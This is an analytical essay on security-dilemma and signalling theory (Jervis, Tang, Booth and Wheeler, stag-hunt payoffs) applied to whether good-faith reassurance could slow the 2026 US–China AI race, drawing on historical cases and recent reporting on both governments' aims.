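# Reassurance and signalling between AI rivals: can good-faith communication slow an arms race?

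## Arms races, mutual fear and what a signal is

An arms race is a contest in which two rivals build up their weapons in response to each other. For more than seventy years, scholars of international security have asked why arms races start between states that would both rather avoid them, and whether the rivals could slow one by convincing each other that they mean no harm. The same questions now arise for artificial intelligence (AI), because the United States and China are competing to build the most capable systems, and so are the companies that train them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building the technology forgoes its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". If the rivals on the other side reason the same way, so that each side races only because the other does, could they tell each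 other so and be believed?

In *Arms Races* (1958), the political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race as a competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states or coalitions that results from "conflicting purposes or mutual fears". From the outside, a race driven by fear looks much like one driven by ambition. The United States expanded its navy in the 1880s and 1890s apparently without regard to what any other power was doing, so Huntington did not count this as an arms race.

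Other definitions are based on spending. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses one from the scholar Michael Wallace, which requires military spending on both sides to grow by more than 10 percent a year, against a historical average of 4 to 5 percent. Military AI did not meet that threshold. One estimate put American defence spending on AI research at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. That figure is six years old and a poor guide to 2026. It also leaves out private investment, which was already much larger, though the article argues that most of that money does not go into weapons. The article prefers to call the competition a security dilemma.

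The political scientist John Herz and the historian Herbert Butterfield arrived at that idea at about the same time. Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups with no authority above them gather power to be safe from attack, which makes their neighbours feel less safe and do the same, and the cycle repeats. Butterfield thought the problem was psychological. As Booth and Wheeler (2008) explain in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, he believed that people who know their own intentions are peaceful cannot enter into the other side's "counter-fear", so they do not see how threatening their precautions look. Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming this, but Herz disagreed, according to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, a study of Herz's thought. Robert Jervis then tied the idea to game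 theory in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). His definition, which later writers still quote, is that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy big enough to protect its shipping, but a navy that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whether or not the British meant to do so.

Taken literally, Jervis's definition of the security dilemma covers aggressors as well. The political scientist Shiping Tang later reserved the term for states that do not intend to threaten each other and arm out of uncertainty. The narrower sense suits a question about reassurance, since only a state that means no harm can honestly reassure others. A spiral is a self-reinforcing rise in tension or arms, and it can result from real hostility as well as from a security dilemma.

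### Two payoff tables

Jervis borrowed his main illustration from Rousseau. A party of hunters can trap a stag, which they all prefer to rabbit, if everyone stays at his post. If one runs off after a rabbit, he eats rabbit and the others get nothing. Among states, staying at the post means refraining from arming ("cooperating" in game theory) and chasing the rabbit means arming ("defecting"). Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give the four outcomes the values 2, 1, 0 and −1. In each cell, the first number is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

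Stag hunt:

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| A arms | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A arms | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Only the 2 and the 1 have changed places. In the prisoner's dilemma the best outcome is to arm while the other side holds back, and this makes arming the better choice whatever the other side does: 2 beats 1 if B holds back, and 0 beats −1 if B arms. Both states therefore arm and get 0, although both would have preferred the 1 that mutual restraint pays. (Jervis adds that this holds for a game played once. If the two sides expect to meet again indefinitely, restraint can become worth their while.)

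In the stag hunt, no player gains by exploiting another. A does best to match B, since holding back when B holds back gives A 2 rather than 1, and arming when B arms gives A 0 rather than −1. A's choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. Jervis lists some reasons a hunter who wants stag might still doubt his companions. One companion may misunderstand the situation, lack self-control when a rabbit runs past, or distrust a third hunter. Talk can even make this worse, because a hunter who voices his suspicions gives the others a reason to think he is about to leave, and so a reason to leave first.

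A player with stag-hunt preferences is a benign type in these models, and a player with prisoner's-dilemma preferences is a hostile type. Each state knows its own type and has to guess the other's. Trust is the probability, *t*, that it gives to the other being benign. Suppose that A is benign, and that B will hold back if benign and arm if hostile. Then A can expect the following:

- from holding back: 2 × *t* + (−1) × (1 − *t*) = 3*t* − 1
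- from arming: 1 × *t* + 0 × (1 − *t*) = *t*

Holding back has the higher expected value when 3*t* − 1 is greater than *t*, which means *t* is above one half. If both states are benign but each puts the chance that the other is benign at 40 percent, each expects 0.2 from holding back and 0.4 from arming. Both therefore arm and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had held back.

The threshold of one half depends on these particular payoffs. If a state that holds back while its rival arms stands to lose 3 instead of 1, the threshold rises to three quarters. Jervis thought this loss was the strongest driver of the security dilemma, and observed that a hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to chase the rabbit even if he trusts his friends. If mutual arming is expensive and leaves each side with −0.5 instead of 0, the threshold falls to one third. Governments can sometimes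 change these payoffs, and they can also use communication to try to change *t*.

Governments do not always know which game they are in. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson compared a British railway alone (a considerable defensive advantage), a Russian railway alone (much worse for Britain) and a railway on each side (money spent and nothing gained), and recommended building. He never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. Whether Britain was in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether it would have preferred that outcome to a British railway alone.

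### Signals, cheap and costly

A signal is a statement or act from which others can learn something they cannot observe directly, such as the sender's intentions. Cheap talk is a statement that the sender loses nothing by making, whether it is true or false. A costly signal is an act or commitment that a sender with other intentions would lose too much by copying.

The seller of a used car knows whether the engine is sound. The buyer doesn't, but would pay $1,000 more for a car with a sound one. "It runs perfectly" is cheap talk, because the owner of a bad car can say it too. A promise of free repairs for a year tells the buyer more if it would cost the owner of a sound car about $100 and the owner of a bad one about $2,000. The owner of the bad car would lose $1,000 by making the promise and so doesn't make it, which means a buyer who hears it can conclude that the engine is sound. This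 works only if the repairs would cost the owner of a bad car more than the extra $1,000 from the sale. If they cost only $800, that owner would make the promise too, and the buyer would learn nothing from it.

Reassurance is an attempt to convince a rival that one's intentions are benign, much as the car seller's promise is meant to reassure the buyer about the engine. States also signal resolve, which is their willingness to accept losses or fight for what they want. A car buyer can easily claim resolve by saying "not a dollar more," but walking out and giving up the car is stronger evidence of it. Jervis argued that nuclear weapons made resolve matter more than before, because neither side can fend off an attack and each relies on the other believing that it would run terrible risks to protect its vital interests.

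Booth and Wheeler say a leader must decide what a rival's weapons are for, and then whether to respond with signals that deter or signals that reassure. The British government faced both decisions in the mid-1930s, when it was unsure what the new Nazi regime wanted. Confrontation might inflame German nationalism, but reassurance might let Germany gain a lead if an arms race followed. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) gives the standard advice for dealing with a rival known to be greedy, which is to strengthen one's forces and communicate resolve. He says the case is less simple when the rival is merely insecure.

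The payoff tables show why a state has reason to doubt a rival that says "we mean no harm". Whether a state plans to arm or to hold back, it does better if its rival holds back. A hostile state gets 2 instead of 0 if its rival believes it and holds back, so it has reason to say the same thing. Yoder and Haynes list acts that could be more convincing: cutting military investment, passing up an easy chance to expand, and buying weapons that are mainly good for defence. A state with plans of conquest gives up more by taking these steps than a state without them. More generally, Kydd (2000) writes in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

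### Weapons that defend and weapons that attack

Buying defensive weapons reassures a neighbour only if the neighbour can see that they are defensive. In private life, people can usually protect themselves without alarming anyone but criminals. Jervis's examples are putting bars on the windows and avoiding dark streets. He thought that where states can similarly tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, the distinction "comes close to abolishing" the security dilemma, because a state can then make itself safer without making anyone else less safe.

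A frightened neighbour gains partly because it can work out a state's aims from the weapons that state buys. It also gets warning, since an aggressor has to acquire attacking weapons before using them, which takes time and is hard to hide. Until that happens, the neighbour can keep its own arms low. If all the states concerned are content with things as they are, they can go further and ban attacking weapons.

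Jervis counts a weapon as purely defensive if it can keep an enemy out of one's territory but cannot enter his. Forts and fixed guns qualify, and so does a railway gauge that foreign trains cannot use. Most weapons are harder to classify. Tanks led the German thrust through the Ardennes in 1940, but a well-placed French reserve of tanks would have been the best means of cutting it off. Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit planes that come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Booth and Wheeler give the example of missile defence, which the George W. Bush administration presented as protection against Iran and North Korea. Critics abroad saw it as a shield behind which the United States might one day launch a disarming nuclear strike. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, after years of disarmament talks between the world wars, concluded that a weapon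 is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, sensibly replied that some weapons are plainly on one side of the line, even if nobody can say exactly where it runs.

States infer each other's intentions from weapons, with mixed success. In January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain reasoned well when he asked in reply why Germany wanted more weapons, since it was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack. At the London naval conference of 1930, the United States wanted to limit Japan's heavy cruisers to 60 percent of the American number, while Japan had asked for 70. A Japanese spokesman reasoned similarly, saying that the Japanese public would take the difference as a sign that the Americans wished to keep the possibility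 of attack. Jervis warns that such inferences are often wrong, because states underestimate how much they menace others, and that a wrong inference deepens the security dilemma.

Telling offensive weapons from defensive ones also helps less when attack is much easier than defence. A peaceful state may then be unable to afford to protect itself with defensive weapons alone, so it buys offensive ones and looks like an aggressor.

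AI is harder than a tank to classify as military or civilian. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* compares it to electricity and the internal combustion engine, general-purpose technologies with military uses among many others. A rival who sees a data centre being built cannot tell from the building what its computers will do.

### The AI rivals in late 2026

The leading American developers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money, with Anthropic ahead. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and Anthropic has since announced voluntary steps. The tone between governments is harsher. In January the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to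 "accelerate America's military AI dominance", a phrase that the Kroc Institute, a peace research centre, quotes with some alarm. Amodei's September essay also asked Washington to keep powerful chips from China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China dismissed his plan. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and asks how China would react if the Americans gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

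## Tang's account of when a rivalry is a security dilemma

Reassurance may slow an arms race with a frightened rival, but it only gives a rival that is planning an attack more time to prepare. A government would therefore like to know which kind of rival it faces before it says anything, and the term "security dilemma", as most people use it, doesn't help much with this. The definition in the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) is typical. Like Jervis's, it has no test of intentions, so Britain and Germany in the late 1930s would count as being in a security dilemma, even though Hitler wanted to conquer his neighbours.

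Tang set out his stricter definition in *The Security Dilemma*, a 2009 article in *Security Studies*. He built it from the work of Butterfield, Herz and Jervis, and argued that most of the varieties later scholars had added were not security dilemmas.

### What the definition requires

De Jonge's *On Unintended Consequences* (2019), a student thesis at Leiden University that tests Tang's version of the security dilemma, also compares the concept's founders, who disagreed about its cause and scope. Butterfield traced the dilemma to human sinfulness and thought it might underlie all human conflict. Herz traced it to anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, and did not think it explained every war, citing the Second World War as an exception.

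In Tang's combined version, two states live under anarchy and neither intends to threaten the other. (He calls a state like this a defensive realist state, and one that does intentionally threaten others an offensive realist state.) Each fears that the other is a predator or will turn into one, so both arm, and the cycle that Herz described begins. Tang breaks this story into eight aspects:

1. The ultimate source of the dilemma is anarchy.
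2. Under anarchy, states cannot be certain of each other's present and future intentions, so they tend to fear each other.
3. Nobody creates the dilemma on purpose. It exists only between two defensive realist states.
4. Fear leads both states to accumulate power for defence, and some of that power is inevitably capable of attack.
5. The process reinforces itself and often leads to worse relations and arms races.
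6. Some attempts to gain security defeat themselves, leaving a state with more power but less security.
7. The result can be tragic, such as a war that the two states could have avoided.
8. Material and psychological factors make the dilemma more or less severe.

Tang considers three of these necessary for a security dilemma: anarchy, the absence of malign intentions on both sides, and some accumulation of power. The rest follow from these three or affect how severe the dilemma becomes.

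Tang (2010), in *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict*, does not treat self-defeating behaviour as essential to a security dilemma, though many people would regard it as the mark of one. Such behaviour also occurs without a security dilemma, since deterrence often backfires, and Hitler wanted to win the Second World War but lost it. And even in a security dilemma, some precautions do make a state safer. Anarchy is essential, but it only makes the dilemma possible. The United States and Canada have no government above them, yet neither arms against the other. Anarchy can also arise inside a country whose central authority has collapsed, which is why scholars applied the idea of the security dilemma to the wars in Yugoslavia.

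Tang disagrees with Jervis about what determines the severity of a security dilemma. Jervis gave great weight to whether attack or defence has the advantage. Tang calls this offence-defence balance "a theoretical hoax that holds little value", and complains that other scholars mistake the theory built on it for part of the security dilemma.

In Tang's account, anarchy produces uncertainty, which produces fear. Fear leads to competition for power, which activates a dormant security dilemma, and the active dilemma can lead to war through a spiral. This process often stops before war. Tang argues that a genuine security dilemma generally does not lead states to war, whereas Butterfield thought that the greatest war in history could break out between "two Powers both of which were desperately anxious to avoid a conflict". Tang's definition makes his conclusion almost unavoidable, because war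 requires some state to decide to attack, and a state that has decided to attack no longer counts as a defensive realist state.

Much of Tang's account therefore depends on his distinction between intentions and motives. A motive is a preference over outcomes, such as wanting to be secure or wanting a neighbour's oil, while an intention is a preference over ways of behaving. He says that all states want power, but only malign ones seek it by deliberately threatening others.

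Tang's use of "benign" does not exactly match that of the game models. In those models, a benign type is a player with certain payoffs, which is closer to what Tang calls motive. Suppose a state with stag-hunt payoffs distrusts its rival enough to "defect". Tang would still call it benign if defecting means buying more missiles for protection, but malign if it means invading first, although its payoffs are the same in both cases.

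### The varieties that Tang rejects

Jack Snyder's essay on the First World War, *Perceptions of the Security Dilemma in 1914* (1985), introduced the "imperialist's dilemma", in which at least one state wants to expand at another's expense but would rather compromise than fight a major war. Tang objects that this pairs a malign state with a benign one, so the conflict starts from ambition rather than uncertainty. He also thinks the category misled other scholars. Stuart Kaufman drew on Snyder when he applied the security dilemma to ethnic wars, whose participants, in Kaufman's words, "actively want to harm each other".

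In Snyder's defence, an aggressor can be frightened as well as greedy. Its bullying and its victim's precautions can provoke each other until the two states fight a war neither wanted, and a government that ignores the aggressor's fear may end up fighting a state that would have settled. Tang can accept this, since he would call the process a spiral rather than a security dilemma. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it matters in practice because reassurance could remove the aggressor's fear without reducing its ambition.

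Nicholas Wheeler and Ken Booth, in a 1992 chapter, described a "deliberate" security dilemma, in which one state makes another insecure on purpose. Tang considers this close to a contradiction, because his predecessors were describing unintended harm. But Wheeler and Booth were interested in the decision facing the threatened state, and their later work makes that decision the centre of the concept. A state that sees troops massing on its border has the same decision to make whether the other government wants to invade, wants to deter, or is holding an exercise with little thought for its neighbours.

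Alan Collins is a harder case because he once held a view close to Tang's. In *Reply*, Collins (1999) told a critic that the security dilemma "operates amongst status-quo powers" and that uncertainty alone does not explain it. In support, he quoted Herz, who blamed the Second World War on "one man's, or one regime's, ambition" rather than on a German security dilemma. Collins (2004) later named a further variety in *State-Induced Security Dilemma*, in which a state seeks security by keeping others insecure. The Soviet Union's treatment of Eastern Europe after 1945 is an obvious candidate.

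A state can threaten its neighbours intentionally without wanting new territory. It then counts as a status-quo power but still fails Tang's test, which is one reason he considers the familiar division between status-quo and revisionist states misleading. One could object that such a state wants only safety, and that its policy may defeat itself in the way Herz described, by filling its borders with people who hate it. Persuading it that friendly neighbours would protect it better than intimidated ones might solve the problem.

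Glaser's distinction between greedy and insecure states raises that possibility more generally. In his definition, too, the insecure state alarms others "unintentionally", so he and Tang would agree in ordinary cases. They disagree about states that expand because they are afraid. Jervis mentioned Metternich, the Austrian statesman, who justified supervising the politics of the Italian states by saying that disorder there would disturb Austria. Metternich was interfering in other countries for the sake of security, and Tang refuses to call any such policy defensive. In his 2010 article he treats expansion as a signature of malign intentions, and says that accepting "defensive" expansion would erase the difference between benign and malign states.

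Glaser has a good point, though, if the purpose is to decide whether reassurance can work. A state that expands out of fear might stop once the fear is gone, while a greedy state would not, yet Tang's definition puts both in the same category. Tang is right that they are equally dangerous today, and that a neighbour who disarms in front of either takes a terrible risk. But a government that has survived the immediate danger would also want to know the motive, because it determines whether the rival's strategy could change.

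Some scholars think this argument has gone on too long. Mitchell (2019), in *The cycle of insecurity*, includes definitional disputes among the things that have obscured the main insight, and would keep the security dilemma as a model of a dynamic "inherent in all conflict". Tang calls that dynamic the spiral. Using one term for both is convenient for describing how conflicts grow, but it doesn't help identify which conflicts would respond to a promise of good behaviour.

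### A continuum that runs both ways

Tang replaces the varieties he rejects with a continuum along which a rivalry can move. Intentions and the competition for power determine the rivalry's position on it.

| Stage | Intentions | State of the rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant security dilemma | Neither side malign | Uncertainty, but little competition for power |
| Deep security dilemma | Neither side malign | Both sides arm, and each takes the other's arms as a sign of hostility |
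| Expansionist threat | One side malign | One side threatens on purpose and the other defends itself |
| Deadlock | Both sides malign | Each side threatens the other on purpose |

The important boundary is between the deep security dilemma and the expansionist threat. A state crosses it when its strategy changes from defensive to offensive, though its goals can stay the same. Years of fear may convince its leaders that they will be safe only if their neighbour is weakened or conquered. In Tang's terms, the rivalry is then a spiral that no longer contains a security dilemma, even if it began as one.

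Tang's discussion of Croatia shows that how a leader became an aggressor matters little to whether a conflict is a security dilemma. Paul Roe had analysed the conflict between Croats and Serbs there as a security dilemma. Tang disagrees because he considers the Croatian president, Franjo Tudjman, an aggressor. He allows that the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, may have made Tudjman one through his rhetoric and behaviour, but says Tudjman would still be an aggressor. Milosevic may have been an aggressor too, in which case the two were in a deadlock.

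The Cold War is Tang's best-known example of movement in both directions. Relations between the Soviet Union and the United States steadily worsened between about 1944 and 1948, in what he calls a classic spiral. Tang says that this was neither a security dilemma nor the product of one, because the Soviet Union under Stalin was a malign state. He differs here from the many accounts that treat it as the textbook security dilemma, with two exhausted victors misreading each other's precautions. After Stalin died in 1953, the relationship moved back towards a genuine security dilemma, as Moscow's intentions became less malign while the weapons and the suspicion remained.

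If this is right, American reassurance could have achieved little before 1953 and might have achieved more afterwards. But Washington could hardly see the change that mattered, because Stalin's successors inherited his army, his alliances and most of his rhetoric. When they sent tanks into Hungary in 1956, an American could take this as proof of unchanged ambition or as the act of a frightened government holding on to what it had. By Tang's own standard, threatening a neighbour to keep it in line is malign, so on his reading the Soviet Union could be malign towards Hungary and much less so towards the United States. This is consistent, since Tang applies the concept to pairs of states, but it makes rivalries harder to classify.

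### Real conflicts and imagined ones

Rivals in a security dilemma may have a real conflict of interest. In 1959 the economist Kenneth Boulding distinguished real from illusory incompatibility between nations, and some writers before Tang thought a security dilemma involved only the illusory kind. Tang separates the question of whether the rivals could reconcile their interests from the question of whether they believe they could. Combining the two questions gives a grid of four cells.

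Two states might share a river that supplies 100 units of water a year. If one needs 50 units and the other needs 40, their interests conflict because each would like more, but they can settle the conflict. If they need 70 and 50, no division will meet both states' needs.

| | They believe they can settle it | They believe they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Needs of 50 and 40 | They sign a treaty | Each arms to protect water that it would have got anyway |
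| Needs of 70 and 50 | They negotiate, and at least one of them is in for a shock | They compete, and both understand why |

Communication can change what the two states believe, but not how much water they need. In the upper row, changing beliefs is enough, because a state that thought its neighbour wanted 70 units has less reason to arm once it learns that the neighbour needs only 50. In the lower row, successful reassurance is harmful because it persuades a state to rely on an agreement that cannot last. The familiar example is Chamberlain's belief at Munich in 1938 that he could satisfy Hitler.

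The test of intentions still applies when using the grid. Tang says that two states that wrongly think their security interests clash are in a classic security dilemma, provided that neither has malign intentions towards the other. If one of them decides to seize the dam, the threat becomes real, even though there is still enough water for both and their interests still don't clash. A peaceful neighbour would then need to protect itself before correcting the misunderstanding.

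Jason Ralph, a critic of Collins, doubted that outsiders can judge an incompatibility to be illusory. Collins replied by citing the political scientist Myron Weiner, who said that one has to separate real and reasonably perceived threats from "paranoid notions of threat or mass anxieties". But Collins admitted, quoting Barry Buzan, that working out what is a threat, and to whom, can be "a tricky business".

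### What to do with the fear

In *Fear in International Politics* (2008), Tang argued that there are only two basic positions on how states should deal with uncertainty about each other's intentions. One is to assume the worst. The other is to try to reduce the uncertainty and not always assume the worst. He thinks neither position follows from anarchy, and that each is a further assumption a theorist has to make.

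Offensive realists, who hold that great powers must seek to dominate in order to survive, assume the worst. Barry Posen, quoted by Booth and Wheeler, explained that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible". Booth and Wheeler call this general outlook fatalist logic. They contrast it with a "mitigator" logic, in which institutions and predictable rules might dampen competition for a time, and a "transcender" logic, in which societies could in principle build lasting trust. Fatalism still has defenders. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, describes great-power competition as endemic to the modern state system, and Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, finds that great powers are always under the security dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete.

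In the stag hunt, a state that assumes the worst sets its trust in the rival at zero. Even if it is benign itself, it expects −1 from restraint and 0 from arming, so it always arms. No signal can change its mind, because a probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. It therefore gives up the payoff of 2 from mutual restraint, even when the rival is benign and signals this as clearly as it can.

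Posen moves from "the worst is possible" to "assume the worst" in one sentence, and that step needs an argument. People do not usually act as if every possible disaster were certain. The step is more reasonable when a single mistake would be fatal and there is no way to learn more. Much of the dispute between the two camps is about how often states are in that position.

Tang thinks states can learn more, partly through reassurance. In his 2010 article, he argues that a state can read a rival's present intentions by watching how the rival treats other states, or by signalling its own benign intentions and seeing how the rival reacts. A gesture meant to calm the rival therefore also tests it. If a state pulls some troops back from a border, a benign neighbour may well pull back some of its own, while a malign one is more likely to move into the gap or demand a further withdrawal.

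A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a state can learn from such a probe. Suppose a state believes there is a 40 percent chance that its rival is benign, which is too low for it to hold back in the stag hunt. It makes a small concession, and thinks a benign rival would reciprocate 80 percent of the time and a hostile rival 30 percent of the time.

Out of 100 rivals like this one, 40 would be benign, and 32 of those would reciprocate. Of the 60 hostile ones, 18 would. Since 32 of the 50 rivals that reciprocate are benign, a returned gesture raises trust from 40 to 64 percent, and holding back becomes the better choice. If the rival does nothing, trust falls to 16 percent. But if hostile rivals also reciprocate eight times in ten, because they recognise the test and risk little by returning the gesture, trust stays at 40 percent. Kydd's model deals with how risky a step has to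 be before a hostile player would act differently. The risk a state can take is also limited, because exposing its motives may endanger it, as Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*.

Reactions are not easy to interpret either. In Collins's account of the late Cold War, the United States responded rather ungenerously to a benign Soviet signal. Mikhail Gorbachev announced cuts in Soviet troop levels in December 1988, and early in 1989 the Bush administration was advocating a policy of "status quo plus". The Reagan administration had earlier seemed intent on "pocketing the concessions", believing that its own toughness had produced them. Ralph thought the Americans doubted Gorbachev's ability to carry out his goals more than the goals themselves.

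A Soviet analyst who treated the American reaction as a test result could have concluded that the United States was hostile. But a government might react the same way because it believes pressure is working, or because it is waiting to see whether the reformer survives. A probe that gets no reply can leave the sender more suspicious. Collins adds that Washington's competitive approach helps to explain why Russians felt betrayed in the 1990s.

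### Intentions that nobody can see

Tang's account depends on intentions, which nobody can observe. Offensive realists make this objection most strongly. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither the domestic characteristics of states nor their behaviour offers a reliable basis for judging what they intend. If he is right, Tang has defined the security dilemma by something states cannot reliably know, and neither of his two methods for finding it out works.

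In his definition, Tang separates what a security dilemma is from how anyone identifies one. Discussing leaders who may or may not hate another ethnic group, he concedes that it is difficult to know what they really think at the time, but calls this "a totally different issue". Criminal law makes a similar distinction. Murder is defined as a killing with a certain intent, even though jurors can't see into a defendant's mind. They infer the intent from what the defendant did, and are sometimes wrong.

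Booth and Wheeler would reply that a leader has to act before the rival's intentions are known. In their account, the security dilemma is a problem for the decision-maker, who faces "unresolvable uncertainty" about a rival's motives, intentions and capabilities. It lasts as long as the uncertainty does. Once a government concludes that its rival is a definite threat, it faces a "strategic challenge" instead. If that conclusion was mistaken, and two peaceful states have made each other less safe, Booth and Wheeler call the result a "security paradox".

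Booth and Wheeler's security paradox means nearly the same thing as Tang's security dilemma. They say that many people "erroneously" confuse the paradox with the dilemma. Tang says that Booth and Wheeler have "serious misunderstandings" of the dilemma.

British leaders unsure about Nazi Germany in the mid-1930s were in a security dilemma by Booth and Wheeler's definition but not by Tang's, because Hitler was malign whether or not anyone in London had realised it. Booth and Wheeler better describe what it was like to be in the British cabinet. But their term applies equally to a government facing Hitler and to one facing a nervous neighbour, so it cannot be used to identify when reassurance would have worked. Tang's can, at least in hindsight, though even then people may disagree. As Booth and Wheeler point out, historians with plenty of time and documents still argue about what past leaders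 meant. Tang's claim about Stalin is open to the same kind of argument.

Rosato's objection is strongest against anyone who needs certainty. In the stag hunt, a state only needs trust above some threshold, and evidence well short of proof might be enough. The threshold rises with the stakes. If a state that holds back while its rival arms would lose 9, trust has to exceed 90 percent, and if it would lose 99, trust has to exceed 99 percent. Evidence that is good enough in a dispute over fishing rights may be quite inadequate in one over national survival, so analysts who want to place AI rivals on Tang's continuum first have to decide how large the loss would be.

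In a student thesis, De Jonge applied Tang's scheme to the Cold War and to the tensions between China and Japan. De Jonge found that the scheme had "great explanatory power" but could not adequately assess a conflict still in progress, because some of the necessary input is "simply unknowable". De Jonge still thought it useful for examining a situation from several angles. Two cases are a weak test, but the result is roughly what one would expect from a definition that depends on hidden facts.

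Future intentions are even harder to read than present ones. A rival that responds warmly to every gesture shows something about its current government, but governments change. Booth and Wheeler write that defence planners tend to think other states' motives, "even if peaceful now, might not be in the future". Tang treats reading present intentions and forecasting later ones as separate problems, and a probe can help only with the first.

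## Which kind of rivalry the AI race is

The rivalry between the United States and China over AI fairly clearly meets two of Tang's three requirements for a security dilemma, anarchy and the accumulation of power. The third, that neither side has malign intentions, is harder to judge, and people who study China disagree even about whether it is racing.

### Anarchy and power

No authority stands above Washington and Beijing. *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an article on AI governance in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, observes that international law is poorly suited to autonomous weapons and that no state can manage AI's dangers alone. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a state with a decisive advantage in AI could replace this anarchy with hierarchy, a possibility Tang did not have to consider.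 Anarchy is permanent in an ordinary security dilemma, but in an AI race each government may fear that the other is about to end it by winning.

Both states are accumulating power. Four American companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for this year, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, and total American spending on computing infrastructure may pass $2.8 trillion by 2029. Chinese companies have far less computing power, but their results are not far behind. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 came fourth in an independent ranking of 189 models. Most of this build-up is commercial, but some is plainly military. Zhou also cites foreign reports that American forces used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran.

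### Is China racing?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches capable people at most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far beyond them. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) says that American companies are the ones racing, and it calls many Americans' belief that China wants to get there first a "misleading narrative". Brookings describes Chinese developers competing on efficiency, adoption, and putting AI into cars, phones and robots. According to VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026), Chinese officials care most about widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer.

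Other sources, however, suggest that China is pursuing AGI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that the Party now regards general intelligence as attainable and necessary, and quotes the head of Alibaba, Eddie Wu, as saying that "the ultimate goal is ASI". *Wuhan's AI Development*, by Hannas, Chang and Chou, finds that China's top state-funded institutes are looking for other routes to AGI, in which an AI learns by acting in the real world. An older study, CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, says that Chinese scientists work under a mandate to gain a "first mover advantage".

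Some of the disagreement comes from translation. According to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, the Politburo stressed the "development of artificial general intelligence" in the spring of 2023. But a commenter on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* argues that the Chinese phrase, 通用人工智能, is better translated as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which need not mean a machine that outperforms people at everything.

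There is good evidence that China wants very capable AI, but much weaker evidence that its leaders think arriving first decides everything. When Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to help its own chip industry, according to Brookings. A government that expected the winner to dominate the world within a few years would probably have bought every chip it could get. This suggests that a shortage of chips is not the only reason China looks relaxed. The attitude may be changing, at least in companies. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI firms now take AGI seriously but not yet ASI, although the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

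### What the two governments intend

Even knowing for certain whether a state is racing to build superintelligence would not settle what it intends. A state may race out of fear, without meaning to threaten anyone, and one with aggressive aims toward its neighbours may be in no hurry to build superintelligence.

The American record is mixed. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration called its 2025 action plan *Winning the Race*. Successive administrations have used export controls to keep advanced chips from China. But Trump relaxed some of those controls, and in November he said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails". American advocates of racing usually justify it as self-defence, though some want more than safety. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes an earlier essay in which Amodei hoped democracies would use AI to achieve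 "robust military superiority". Chinese planners can read that essay, although Amodei does not speak for the government.

China's official language is gentler. In *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, Chen and Gu (2026) report Xi's call to guide AI with "human wisdom and international consensus". This is weak evidence of benign intent, since a hostile government would say the same. China also claims Taiwan, where a large share of the world's advanced chips are made. An attempt to take the island by force would be malign by Tang's standard, at least towards Taiwan, and would also threaten the American AI industry.

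Each side also reads the other's caution as a trick. In September, while Americans argued about whether to slow AI development, Chinese experts said that both American camps wanted to contain China. They were quoted in Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), which relays a Chinese state newspaper. A deep security dilemma would produce this kind of mutual suspicion, but so would real hostility.

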